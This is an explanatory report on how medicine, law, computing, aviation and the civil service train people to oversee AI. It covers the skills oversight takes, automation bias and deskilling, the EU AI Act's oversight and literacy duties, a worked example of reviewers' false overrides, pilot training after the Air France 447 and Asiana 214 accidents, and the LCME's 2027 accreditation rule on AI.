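# How medicine, law, computing and the civil service train people to oversee AI

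## Who decides what professionals learn, and what overseeing AI requires

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person monitors an AI system and has the ability and authority to correct, override or stop it. Radiologists oversee AI when they check a program's reading of a scan. Lawyers do it when they check a brief written by a large language model, an AI system that is trained on text and produces answers, documents or code on request. Officials do it when they decide whether to follow a computer's recommendation about someone's benefits. Lawmakers and employers increasingly treat these people as the safeguard against a system's mistakes, and they often have to answer for the mistakes they miss.

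Many of the professionals who oversee AI finished their formal training before these systems existed. What they have learned since, and what students learn now, depends on schools, accreditors, licensing bodies and employers, none of which controls all of it. Inadequate training can do more harm than a few missed errors. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do so.

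### Five ways to shape a profession's training

Accreditation is an outside body's formal judgement that a degree programme meets set standards. In the United States, the Liaison Committee on Medical Education accredits medical schools and the American Bar Association accredits law schools. Where a licence depends on a degree from an accredited school, as it generally does for American-trained doctors and lawyers, a school that ignores its accreditor can expect to lose students. No such licence depends on a computing degree accredited by ABET, the main American accreditor in that field, and a programmer can have a long career without an accredited degree or any degree. Even a strong accreditor has limited control over what students learn, because accreditors tend to require that a programme cover a subject, leave the hours and the teaching to the school, and return for a full review only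 after several years.

Within those limits, the school's own faculty writes the curriculum. It can add a course on AI within a year and drop it just as quickly. Students must pass whatever their school makes compulsory, but other schools can set different requirements, so two graduates with the same degree may have learned very different things about AI. Faculties often borrow from competency frameworks, which are published lists of what a trained person should be able to do. A framework is binding only when someone with power over a school, a licence or a job adopts it.

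Graduates must pass a licensing examination before practising. State courts control admission to the bar in most of the United States, and state medical boards license doctors on the basis of a shared national examination. The examination is the most binding of the five for the individual, and students study what the examiners ask about. But candidates usually sit these examinations without AI, so passing shows that they can do the work alone, which matters a good deal for oversight, but not that they can tell a good AI output from a bad one.

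Continuing education is training that qualified professionals take during their careers, sometimes as a condition of keeping a licence. The licensing body typically sets a number of hours and the professional picks the courses. Attendance usually earns the credit, so a compulsory hour on AI guarantees only that professionals attend. Airline pilots are an exception, because they regularly return to the simulator for checks that they can fail.

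Employers can also require almost any training as a condition of the job, and only they can teach the current version of the particular system their staff use. Programmers and most civil servants need no licence, so employer training is almost the only way to ensure they learn to oversee AI. But employers want the work done quickly, and Gaube and colleagues list productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI outputs among the things that undermine oversight.

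### The skills that oversight takes

"Overseeing AI" is too vague to teach or test until someone breaks it into parts. Seven parts cover most of what researchers and lawmakers ask for: doing the task unaided, knowing the system's limits, spotting errors, judging when to rely on the output, intervening, reporting failures, and monitoring performance over many cases. A hospital example from Gaube and colleagues helps show where each comes in. An AI tool examines head scans for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist reviews what it flags.

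A radiologist who oversees an AI tool has to be able to read the scan without it. Otherwise, the radiologist can't form an independent opinion to compare with the tool's output, or take over when the tool fails. Taking over, or "handover", is the least demanding form of effective oversight in the framework, and even that requires all the skill radiologists needed before AI.

To know an AI system's limits, a professional needs to know the specific product, including which patients it handles badly, what its probability score means, and what has changed since the last update. A general course cannot teach this. *AI In Dental Education*, a commentary on the training of dentists, separates three things often called "AI literacy": a conceptual grasp of what AI systems are, knowledge of the applications in one's own field, and the ability to evaluate a specific output against clinical evidence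 and one's own reasoning. A person can understand AI systems well in concept and still have very little ability to evaluate a specific output.

Spotting errors is an example of that applied capacity. Gaube and colleagues treat it as a signal detection task, meaning a search for cues that something is wrong amid many cases where nothing is. The cue has to be available to the overseer, who must then notice it and interpret it correctly. Training helps with noticing and interpreting cues, but it doesn't help if the interface hides them.

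The difficulty grows with AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps with little human input. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of how people verify an agent's work from a record of its steps. With an existing verbose display, participants missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants using it found errors faster and reported more confidence, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully. This suggests that asking participants how confident they feel after a course may be a poor way to evaluate it.

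Judging when to rely on the system involves more than catching errors, because it includes leaving correct outputs alone. Appropriate reliance means accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. How hard this is depends on how much work it takes to check the output. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical diagnosis, suggests that a doctor can check a flagged spot on an image by looking at it, but that checking a fluent diagnostic conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. Sánchez offers this as a hypothesis that no trial has tested. It would explain why the same person might oversee one tool well and another badly.

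Intervening effectively takes more than skill. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on earlier work to list four conditions for an effective overseer: causal power over the system, epistemic access (knowing enough about the situation), self-control, and fitting intentions. Training can improve epistemic access and perhaps self-control. Causal power comes from the employer, who decides, for example, whether a radiologist may overrule the tool and how much time they have to do so.

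Reporting belongs on the list because correcting a single scan helps only one patient. If the tool makes the same mistake on every scan of a certain type, someone who can suspend or retrain it needs to know. Some failures do not show up in single cases at all. Hundreds of American hospitals routinely used the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial program that warns of a dangerous response to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez recounts an outside check on 38,455 hospital stays, which found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge the model's overall record. Finding a failure like that takes stored data, some statistics and someone assigned to look, who need not be the person treating the patient.

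### Automation bias, deskilling and never-skilling

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) describes two forms. In errors of omission, a person misses a problem because no alert appeared, as when a radiologist relaxes because the tool highlighted nothing. These errors are easy to overlook in training because there is no bad output to point to afterwards. In errors of commission, a person follows the system's wrong advice instead of a correct judgement they had made or would have made. Experiments have found automation bias in doctors, including those who had completed a course in AI literacy.

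The other two dangers, deskilling and never-skilling, concern the unaided skill that oversight depends on. Deskilling is losing a skill because a machine now does the work, and never-skilling is failing to acquire it because a machine did the work during training. *AI In Dental Education*, drawing on an article in *Nature Medicine*, adds mis-skilling, in which a learner picks up flawed reasoning by uncritically accepting incorrect AI outputs.

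Different institutions have to deal with deskilling and never-skilling. Deskilling happens to people who have already passed every examination, so only employers and continuing education can catch it. Never-skilling happens in schools and in the first years of practice, where good results may hide it. Greengrass points out that performance with assistance does not reliably indicate what a person has learned, because the effort that the assistance removes may be what makes learning last. For medicine this is still mostly theory. Sánchez's search found one study, in colonoscopy, that measured doctors' unaided performance after routine use of AI. Sánchez proposes, as a research question, testing people without the AI at regular intervals to see whether they get worse, and this is cheap enough to try despite the limited evidence.

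### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, comes closest to setting out these skills in law. It distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems, from deployers, the organisations that use them, and its heaviest duties apply to those responsible for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Annex I covers AI in regulated products, including most medical devices that contain AI.

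Article 14 is about design. Under the wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and must supply them in such a way that the overseers are able to do five things:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so as to detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias;
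- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. The Act does not specify how much training is "necessary", and it sets no syllabus, number of hours or test.

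| Skill | A way to test it | Nearest duty in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task unaided | Ordinary cases with the AI switched off | None by name; "competence" in Article 26(2) |
| Knowing the system's limits | Questions on which inputs this system handles badly | Article 14(4)(a) |
| Spotting errors | Outputs with planted errors | Article 14(4)(a) and (c) |
| Judging when to rely on it | A mix of right and wrong outputs, with a score for each | Article 14(4)(b), for over-reliance only |
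| Intervening | A drill in overriding, stopping and taking over | Article 14(4)(d) and (e) |
| Reporting failures | A written report on a staged incident | Article 26(5), a duty of the organisation |
| Monitoring over many cases | A set of records with a hidden decline in accuracy | Articles 14(4)(a) and 26(5) |

Two entries in the table are weaker than they should be. The Act does not explicitly require overseers to remain able to do the work themselves. It addresses the danger of trusting the machine too much, but has no provision on false override, where a person replaces a correct AI output with a wrong decision.

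Article 4 applies much more widely than the high-risk rules. It covers providers and deployers of any AI system, including chatbots, and concerns AI literacy, meaning general knowledge of what AI systems do, how they fail and how to use them responsibly. A lawyer's drafting tool or a programmer's coding assistant usually falls outside the high-risk category, so Article 4 is normally the only one of the three that matters for their users. Legislators have just weakened it. It originally required organisations to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff, as an earlier European Commission page described it.

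The change came through the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes how the EU institutions split off the part on AI and passed it quickly, so that new deadlines would take effect before the old one of 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has been in force since 27 July 2026. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff", but they need not guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual. The legislators explained that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened small firms in particular.

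Article 4 now requires little of employers. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says on its *AI literacy* page that they need no standardised course, certificate or AI officer. It does advise keeping records, since a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of the duty of care if someone is harmed. Even the older, stricter wording did not oblige employers to measure what their staff knew, according to guidance on the website of Spain's AI agency, AESIA. An employer can therefore comply with Article 4 without checking whether its staff have learned anything.

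The omnibus postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the products of Annex I. Article 4 has applied since 2 February 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026. So in December 2026 the weak duty in Article 4 is in force, while the more demanding duties in Articles 14 and 26 are still one to two years away. Article 14 may also be narrowed before it applies. Under the European Union's amending regulation, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where the article may be limited for products whose own safety legislation already gives equivalent protection. That power does not cover Article 26.

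### When a reviewer adds more errors than they remove

All of this assumes that having a competent person check the output improves the result. It often does, but whether it does in a given case depends on quantities that few organisations measure.

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 5% of which are wrong, and a reviewer checks them all. The reviewer corrects 60% of the errors but also wrongly overrides 3% of the correct outputs. This fixes 30 of the 50 errors and introduces 28.5 new ones among the 950 correct outputs, so the review reduces the total only from 50 errors to 48.5.

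Now let the system improve until it is wrong 1% of the time, and keep the same reviewer.

| Per 1,000 outputs | System wrong 5% of the time | System wrong 1% of the time | Wrong 1%, and the reviewer catches every error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 30 | 6 | 10 |
| Errors the reviewer misses | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| New errors from false overrides | 28.5 | 29.7 | 29.7 |
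| Errors after review | 48.5 | 33.7 | 29.7 |

Review has more than tripled the number of errors, from 10 to about 34. Trainers should worry most about the last column. Even catching every original error would not solve the problem, because nearly all the damage comes from reviewers wrongly changing some of the 990 correct outputs.

The general condition is short. Review reduces errors only when

error rate × detection rate > (1 − error rate) × false override rate.

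The left side is the share of all outputs that the reviewer corrects, and the right side is the share that the reviewer changes from correct to incorrect. The two sides are equal for this reviewer when the system is wrong about 4.8% of the time (0.03 ÷ 0.63). Below that error rate, the organisation would have fewer errors without the reviewer. To reduce errors in the 1% system at the same detection rate, the reviewer would have to override fewer than about 0.6% of correct outputs, or roughly one in 165.

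The example treats all errors as equally bad, but often they are not. A missed haemorrhage is far worse than a needless second look. If a missed error does about five times the harm of a false override, reviewing the 1% system breaks even, and above that ratio it does more good than harm. The example also assumes the reviewer's two rates stay fixed, but someone who has watched a system be right for months may override it less often and also catch fewer of its errors.

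Gaube and colleagues cite evidence that oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases. In their framework, the most demanding kind of success is for people and AI together to do better than either alone, which can be hard to achieve. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it. GPT-4 by itself scored 92%. The physicians were consulting the model, not reviewing its answers, so the trial does not directly measure false override, but their final answers evidently did not benefit from much of the model's ability.

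A training course that teaches people to be suspicious may do harm. Suspicious people catch more of a system's errors but also wrongly override more of its correct outputs, and as systems improve, the wrongful overrides come to outweigh the errors caught. A useful exercise therefore has to include plenty of correct outputs, some of them surprising, and count "fixing" one as a mistake. If a test contained only planted errors, someone who rejected everything would get full marks.

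Overseers also need to learn which outputs to check. Suppose that with the 1% system a warning sign, such as a low confidence score, flags 100 of the 1,000 outputs, which contain 8 of the 10 errors. If the same reviewer checks only those 100, they correct 4.8 errors and introduce about 2.8, so the total number of errors falls from 10 to about 8.

Finally, none of these rates can be measured from a single case. An organisation has to review past decisions and establish whether the person or the machine was right. Counting overrides is not enough, because, as Sánchez notes, a rate near zero may mean either that people accept outputs uncritically or that the system is accurate. As systems improve, monitoring over many cases therefore becomes the skill needed to decide whether anyone should check individual outputs at all. Most doctors, lawyers and officials have never had to learn it.

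## Airline pilots: training to supervise automated flight

Airline pilots have more practice at supervising automation than people in any other profession. On a modern airliner, an autopilot steers, an autothrottle sets the engine power and a flight management computer follows the planned route. Pilots usually fly by hand only for take-off and landing, and spend the rest of the flight watching these systems, ready to take over. Unlike large language models, the systems follow rules that engineers wrote in advance, but supervising them is a similar job.

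The weaknesses of this arrangement have been known since at least 1996, when a team at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, reported that crews had trouble managing automation and keeping track of what was happening. Two later accidents showed that the training still had large gaps.

### Air France 447: a sudden handover

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet between Rio de Janeiro and Paris when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and autothrottle disconnected. The captain was resting, so two co-pilots had to fly by hand, and one of them pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected,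 killing all 228 people on board.

The BEA, France's accident investigation agency, found in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that the original fault, incorrect speed readings, did not last much more than a minute on any of the three displays. Airlines had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, and all three pilots had practised it in a simulator, but neither co-pilot called for it.

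The BEA traced much of this to how the pilots had trained. The co-pilots had met stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at around 10,000 feet, when they knew the stall was coming and had their response ready. They had never practised flying by hand at cruising altitude, where the margin before a stall is much smaller. Their training complied with the regulations. The exercises were "repetitive, well known to crews", so pilots could pass them without having to work out what was wrong while startled.

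The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and no pilot mentioned it. The investigators thought the crew might have taken it for a false alarm, partly because it had gone off briefly at the start. The warning's design made matters worse because it cut out when the measured speed fell too low for the computers to treat as valid. It therefore started again when the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do.

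Pilots on earlier flights had also lost their airspeed readings and failed to apply the procedure. Neither the airlines nor the authorities noticed the pattern, so nobody changed the training.

### Asiana 214: a misread mode

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Boeing 777 was too high as it approached San Francisco in clear weather. Trying to descend faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that instead made the aircraft start to climb, because it was below the altitude set in the system. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. That put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed. None of the three pilots watching the instruments noticed the change. The aircraft got slower and lower until it could no longer climb away, and it struck a seawall short of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

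The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, found that the pilot of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 misunderstood how the autopilot and autothrottle interact. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) partly blames Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training. Boeing disputed the criticism of its system, citing more than 55 million safe landings, according to Aviation Week's *Asiana Flight 214*. Both could be right. If a mode confuses one crew in millions of landings, pilots will not learn about it from experience and need to be taught about it.

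Asiana wanted its pilots to use as much automation as possible, and they usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet. According to the slides in the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, the pilot had flown this kind of approach, without electronic guidance on the descent path, only in a simulator. The supervising captain was flying as an instructor for the first time and had never practised supervising a trainee on a real flight. The captain called out "speed" at 90 feet, too late to help.

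The NTSB listed reliance on automation, along with fatigue and workload, among the reasons the San Francisco crew stopped watching their speed. Such reliance is a familiar danger, known as automation bias. The Air France crew made the opposite mistake and disregarded a correct warning. Training pilots simply to distrust automation might have helped the San Francisco crew, but it would not have helped the Air France crew.

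### Which skills fade

The NTSB thought more hand flying would probably have helped the Asiana pilot notice the falling speed and add power. But hand flying involves several skills, which do not all fade at the same rate.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours each, in a simulator at NASA. The researchers removed the autopilot, then the flight director (a display of which control movements to make), and, in a separate test, the flight management computer. They also secretly introduced three instrument failures and switched off the system that announces them. A co-pilot working for the researchers did what the pilots asked but never volunteered help.

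| Skill | Pilots who practised it at least sometimes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steering from basic instruments, without autopilot or flight director | 2 of 16 | Mostly intact, with some lapses in speed and altitude |
| Navigating without the flight management computer | 0 of 16 | Only 1 of 16 finished without a significant error |
| Recognising and handling failed instruments | 7 of 16 | Nearly all noticed each failure, but many handled it badly |

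The pilots retained their steering skills best, going off course on only one of 48 assignments when they flew an arrival on basic instruments. Their navigation was much worse. They still knew how to operate the older radio equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

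In one of the hidden failures, similar to the one on Air France 447, a blockage made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, and 15 eventually worked out what. But 15 of them also followed the false reading until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings at their airline did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may practise only a few familiar failures, which is close to what the French investigators had found.

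The researchers also asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (0.76). Casner and colleagues take this as a sign that following the automation closely preserves the mental skills needed to fly. Distractible people may also just fly worse, and a sample of 16 pilots is too small to tell which explanation is right.

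No one tested these pilots before their years with automation, so their loss of skill is an inference from their own accounts of their early training and from older research. In a 1971 experiment, for example, pilots' procedural skills deteriorated after four months without flying, while their physical control held up well. The inference is still plausible, and it matters outside aviation. Checking a diagnosis or a legal argument is almost entirely mental work, so deskilling may threaten the skills of doctors and lawyers more than it threatens pilots' manual flying skills.

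### What regulators changed

The American rule on stalls resulted from a different accident, in which a Colgan Air commuter flight stalled near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009 and 50 people died. Congress then passed a law directing the FAA to make airlines train pilots in simulators to recover from stalls and upsets, as the Flight Safety Foundation recounts. An upset is an unintended attitude or speed outside the range of normal flight. The FAA published its rule in the Federal Register in 2013.

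Airlines could not comply straight away, because many simulators lacked the data to reproduce a full stall, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Makers had built them for normal flight. The FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards* (2016) set technical requirements for the new exercises, and airlines had until 12 March 2019 to start the training. Compulsory practice therefore took ten years to introduce after the crash, even with the support of a single national regulator and an act of Congress.

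The rule is section 121.423 of the federal aviation regulations, and its current text is on the eCFR's *Pilots* page, part of the government's online edition. Every airline pilot must practise the following in an advanced simulator:

- slow flight by hand;
- flying by hand without reliable airspeed, the failure that began the Air France accident;
- departures and arrivals by hand;
- recovery from upsets;
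- recovery from a bounced landing;
- recovery from a full stall, with an instructor's guidance.

Pilots may serve only if they have satisfactorily completed this training within the past 24 months, or 36 months for bounced landings. The main weakness is in the last item, because a pilot whose instructor is guiding the recovery knows that a stall is coming. The Air France co-pilots had practised that way. As of July 2026, the FAA had last amended the section in June 2024.

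The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (Advisory Circular 120-123, 2022) goes further, but it is only advice, and airlines may meet the underlying regulations in other ways. The FAA wants airlines to encourage hand flying on ordinary flights, sometimes for a whole departure or arrival, and to let the captain decide when it is safe. It advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. It also counts mental work, such as navigating without the moving map, as part of manual flying.

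Much of the advice reads like a response to the two accidents. Pilots should be able to tell which mode the automation is in, predict what it will do next, and get out of a mode they did not want. Simulator sessions should include unexpected failures, such as failed sensors, and continue to a landing instead of stopping once the crew completes the first steps. Pilots should also rehearse handing control to each other, because after a surprise both may end up flying, with nobody monitoring.

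European regulators addressed the predictable exercises more directly. Under a 2020 amendment to the European Union's rules on air operations, airlines can seek approval to replace traditional recurrent training and checks with "evidence-based training", in which data from accidents, routine flights and earlier training guide the choice of situations to practise. Pilots complete at least six simulator modules over three years. Each module begins with a realistic flight, during which an instructor grades a set of competencies, scoring hand flying and the use of automation separately. Pilots spend the rest of the module practising whatever was weak, and they must reach a minimum grade to keep flying passengers.

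This is probably a better test of judgement than a fixed list of manoeuvres, but it depends on instructors grading consistently. The BEA found that Air France's instructors had no common standard for judging teamwork, and asked for stricter criteria for selecting and training instructors. The scheme is voluntary, so an airline can keep the older system.

### What other professions could copy

Four parts of this system would work outside aviation. Pilots rehearse failures before they meet them at work, practise without the automation, and take tests at fixed intervals, and their right to fly passengers depends on the results. This last part makes airlines pay for the other three, because they cannot roster a pilot whose training has lapsed.

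Each part's effect on safety is hard to isolate because airlines and manufacturers were changing equipment and procedures during the same years. Tests are also limited because people behave well when they know someone is watching. The BEA made this point about official inspections, which were also rare, at about 80 a year for Air France's 350,000 flights. The FAA therefore advises airlines to check their training against recorded flight data and pilots' voluntary reports as well as test results. A hospital or government department could do the same with its own records and would not need a simulator.

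### Where the comparison breaks down

An autopilot has a limited number of modes. Engineers specified what each one does, and a display shows which is active. The Asiana crew misread their autopilot's mode, but an instructor can teach the HOLD mode in an afternoon and test whether a pilot recognises it. Nobody can write a similar list of behaviours for a large language model, which may answer one question correctly and make up the answer to the next in the same confident tone. Trainers can therefore rehearse typical errors but not every possible one.

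Pilots also usually find out quickly when something has gone wrong, because a wrong altitude or route is likely to show up during the flight, on another instrument or on a controller's screen. They still miss many errors, however. The FAA cites an industry sample in which pilots failed to notice 44% of errors in entering data or using automated systems. An official who approves a wrong decision about someone's benefits may never learn of the mistake. Many people who oversee AI would therefore have to get nearly all their feedback from exercises and audits, whereas pilots get some of it from flying.

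The American rule also requires this training separately for each type of aircraft a pilot flies. By contrast, the model behind a lawyer's drafting tool can change several times a year, and the lawyer may not know it has changed.

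## Medical schools: the accreditation rule on AI that takes effect in 2027

No single regulator oversees American doctors throughout their careers the way the FAA oversees airline pilots. One body accredits medical schools, another accredits residencies (the years of supervised hospital work after graduation), and state medical boards issue licences. The body that accredits medical schools now has a rule about AI, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. The rule is one clause long and leaves nearly every decision to the schools.

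### From a list of challenges to a rule

The Liaison Committee on Medical Education (LCME) accredits American MD programmes. Its sponsors are the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), which represents the schools, and the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors. The LCME's *Functions and Structure of a Medical School* (2026) sets out 12 standards, each with several "elements" that a school must satisfy. Schools gather evidence on every element, and a visiting team checks it, normally every eight years.

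In June 2024 the committee listed ten challenges facing medical education. The impact of technology, and AI in particular, came second, after the financing and organisation of schools and health systems (LCME, 2025). The committee was already rewriting its standards, and in February 2025 it approved the outline of a new Standard 7, which covers what schools teach.

That August the federal secretaries of health and education wrote to demand more teaching about nutrition, with "binding assessment requirements". The LCME responded by including nutrition in a new element on health promotion. The LCME (2025) then opened the whole draft to public comment from 7 October 2025 to 7 January 2026. AI appeared in Element 7.2, on patient care, and the slides marked it as a topic not explicitly included in the existing standards.

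According to the LCME's project log, the committee held a public hearing on the last day of the comment period and approved the final text in February 2026. The draft standards for the following year, which the LCME published in July 2026, leave Element 7.2 unchanged, so the rule will probably not become more specific before mid-2029.

It took three years to get from a list of concerns to a binding rule, which is quick for an accreditor. Compulsory stall training for airline pilots took ten. But full visits follow an eight-year cycle, so a school visited in 2026–27, under the old standards, might not have another until about 2034–35. It must still comply from July 2027, and another element requires it to monitor its own compliance, but outsiders might not look closely for years. The LCME is also redesigning the accreditation process, which could change the interval between visits.

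### One added word

The October 2025 draft required "education and experiential learning" in "the appropriate use of artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies" when diagnosing and managing patients. The adopted version requires education and experiential learning "in understanding the appropriate use" of these technologies.

The extra word makes the rule easier to satisfy. A school can use a written question to test whether students understand appropriate use, whereas testing whether they can use an AI tool appropriately requires giving them one and observing them. In its log, the LCME attributes the edits to public comments in general and does not discuss individual words. The word may have been added because schools do not control which AI tools their teaching hospitals buy or whether students may use them.

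After the change, the phrase "experiential learning" still applies to the AI clause, so a school that offers only a lecture would have trouble showing that its students learned from experience. Depending on how strict it is, a visiting team could accept a demonstration or insist on practice.

A second edit to Element 7.6 has drawn less notice but may matter as much for oversight. The draft would have had students learn to build continuous quality assurance and improvement into patient care, but the adopted text omits this. It was the closest the draft came to covering how to monitor performance over many cases, which is how the failures of the Epic Sepsis Model were discovered.

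Element 7.2 does not mention spotting a wrong output, overriding it, reporting it, or tracking a tool's record over time. It also does not require students to be able to make a diagnosis without AI. Other requirements cover some of these skills in general terms. Students must learn evidence-based critical judgement and how to appraise the credibility of information, and schools must directly observe core clinical skills such as taking a history and examining a patient. A demanding school could apply all of these requirements to AI, but a student could also meet them without ever seeing an AI tool make a mistake.

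The element does not mention assessment either. The LCME had linked its later work on Standards 8 and 9, which cover evaluation and assessment, partly to the challenge of AI, but its July 2026 draft rewrites both standards without mentioning AI.

### What schools have to document

The data collection instrument, the form that schools fill in before a visit, goes further than the element. In it, the LCME (2026) asks each school for up to three major learning objectives on the appropriate use of AI in diagnosing and managing disease, and the types of assessment it uses for each. A school that teaches AI without assessing students on it would have to leave the assessment column blank. Schools must also report any gaps in their teaching of emerging technologies and what they have done to address those gaps.

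That is still less than the LCME wants to know about two neighbouring subjects.

| What the school reports | AI | Evidence-based medicine | Nutrition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning objectives | Up to three | Up to three on each of two topics | No |
| Assessment | Types used for each objective | Types used for each objective | Phases of the curriculum that assess it |
| Where students learn it | No | Courses and hospital placements | Phases of the curriculum |
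| Students' own view of the teaching | No | Yes | Yes |

The omission in the last row is the most serious. Students run their own survey as part of accreditation, one of the few pieces of evidence that do not come from the school's administration. They would know whether "experiential learning" about AI meant working through cases or watching a slide presentation. The comparison with nutrition also suggests that political pressure has an effect, since no cabinet secretary wrote to the LCME to demand binding assessment of AI skills.

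### What a school could do to comply

A school could comply most easily with a lecture, an hour in small groups with a chatbot, and a few multiple-choice questions. The learning objectives would begin with verbs like "describe" and "explain". Many visiting teams would probably accept this, but it would do little to prepare students to oversee AI.

A better option is to use a list that schools already keep. The LCME requires each faculty to list the kinds of patients every student must encounter and the skills every student must perform, and to check that they all do. A school could add "review an AI-generated diagnosis" to that list. Its three learning objectives could be to reach a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, to decide correctly whether to accept that answer, and to report a failure to someone who can fix it.

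Suppose students work through 40 cases with a tool that is right in 34 and wrong in 6. For each case, they write down their own diagnosis, see the tool's, and give a final answer. The school records how many of the 6 errors each student corrects and how many of the 34 correct diagnoses they override.

This would be a good exercise but a poor examination, because six errors are too few to measure a student's skill precisely. A student who corrects four of the six scores 67%, but the 95% confidence interval for that student's true rate runs from about 22% to 96%. Measuring the rate to within 10 percentage points would take about 85 wrong outputs (0.67 × 0.33 × (1.96 ÷ 0.10)²), or more than 560 cases with the same tool. The school could make the tool wrong more often, but then students would learn to expect far more errors than they will see in a hospital.

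A school can avoid much of this problem by pooling students' results. A class of 150 would produce 900 decisions about wrong outputs, which is enough to show whether the course is working, especially if different students see different cases. The school could judge who passes on skills that are easier to measure, such as diagnosing without AI.

### How many schools already teach AI

Most schools already include AI in their curricula. AAMC's *Artificial Intelligence Competencies Across the Learning Continuum* cites a curriculum survey in which the share of schools that do so rose from 53% in 2023 to 77% in 2024. The survey covers the United States and Canada, and it includes osteopathic (DO) schools, which the LCME does not accredit.

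The headline figure combines required and optional teaching. *Artificial Intelligence In & For Medical Education* (Lomis, Howley and Whelan, 2024) reports preliminary survey results that separate the two. Of 167 schools, 55 (33%) covered AI in required teaching and 63 (38%) covered it in electives or optional sessions. Some schools did both, so the share with any AI teaching was between 38% and 71%, which is consistent with the 53% for 2023.

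That number matters most, because an elective is unlikely to satisfy a rule about what the curriculum prepares all graduates to do. Part of the rise to 77% may also come from changes in the survey questions. AAMC's *Artificial Intelligence Curricula in U.S. and Canadian Medical Schools* (2025) notes that the 2024 survey included more detailed items on AI than the one before. The survey counts a school as teaching AI whether its students practise catching errors or only hear one talk on ethics.

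### The AAMC's competencies

Schools that need learning objectives can take them from *AI Competencies Across the Learning Continuum*, a national framework published by the AAMC that covers medical school, residency and continuing education. The AAMC presented it to educators at its annual meeting on 8 November 2026. The AAMC planned for a volunteer working group to review the literature and draft the competencies, then revise them using focus groups and a modified Delphi process, in which experts rate proposals over several rounds. This is a reasonable way to find out what experts agree on, but it cannot show that doctors who have the competencies make fewer mistakes.

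The framework is not binding. The AAMC says the competencies in its *New and Emerging Areas in Medicine Competency Series*, which includes the AI list, are "not intended for high-stakes assessment or for purposes of accreditation". This is slightly awkward, because the AAMC is one of the LCME's two sponsors and named alignment with accreditation standards as an aim of the AI project. A school can copy the competencies into its LCME form, but a visiting team has no grounds for faulting a school that ignores them.

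In October 2024, Lomis of the AMA and Howley and Whelan of the AAMC presented an outline of six areas of competence, adapted from three papers published between 2020 and 2023. The outline, which predates the AAMC's framework, shows how lists of this kind tend to treat oversight.

| Area in the 2024 outline | What the doctor should be able to do | Bearing on oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational knowledge | Explain what AI is and describe its uses in health care | Indirect: background for knowing a system's limits |
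| Clinical applications | Use AI and other sources of information to plan a patient's care | Indirect: concerns use more than checking |
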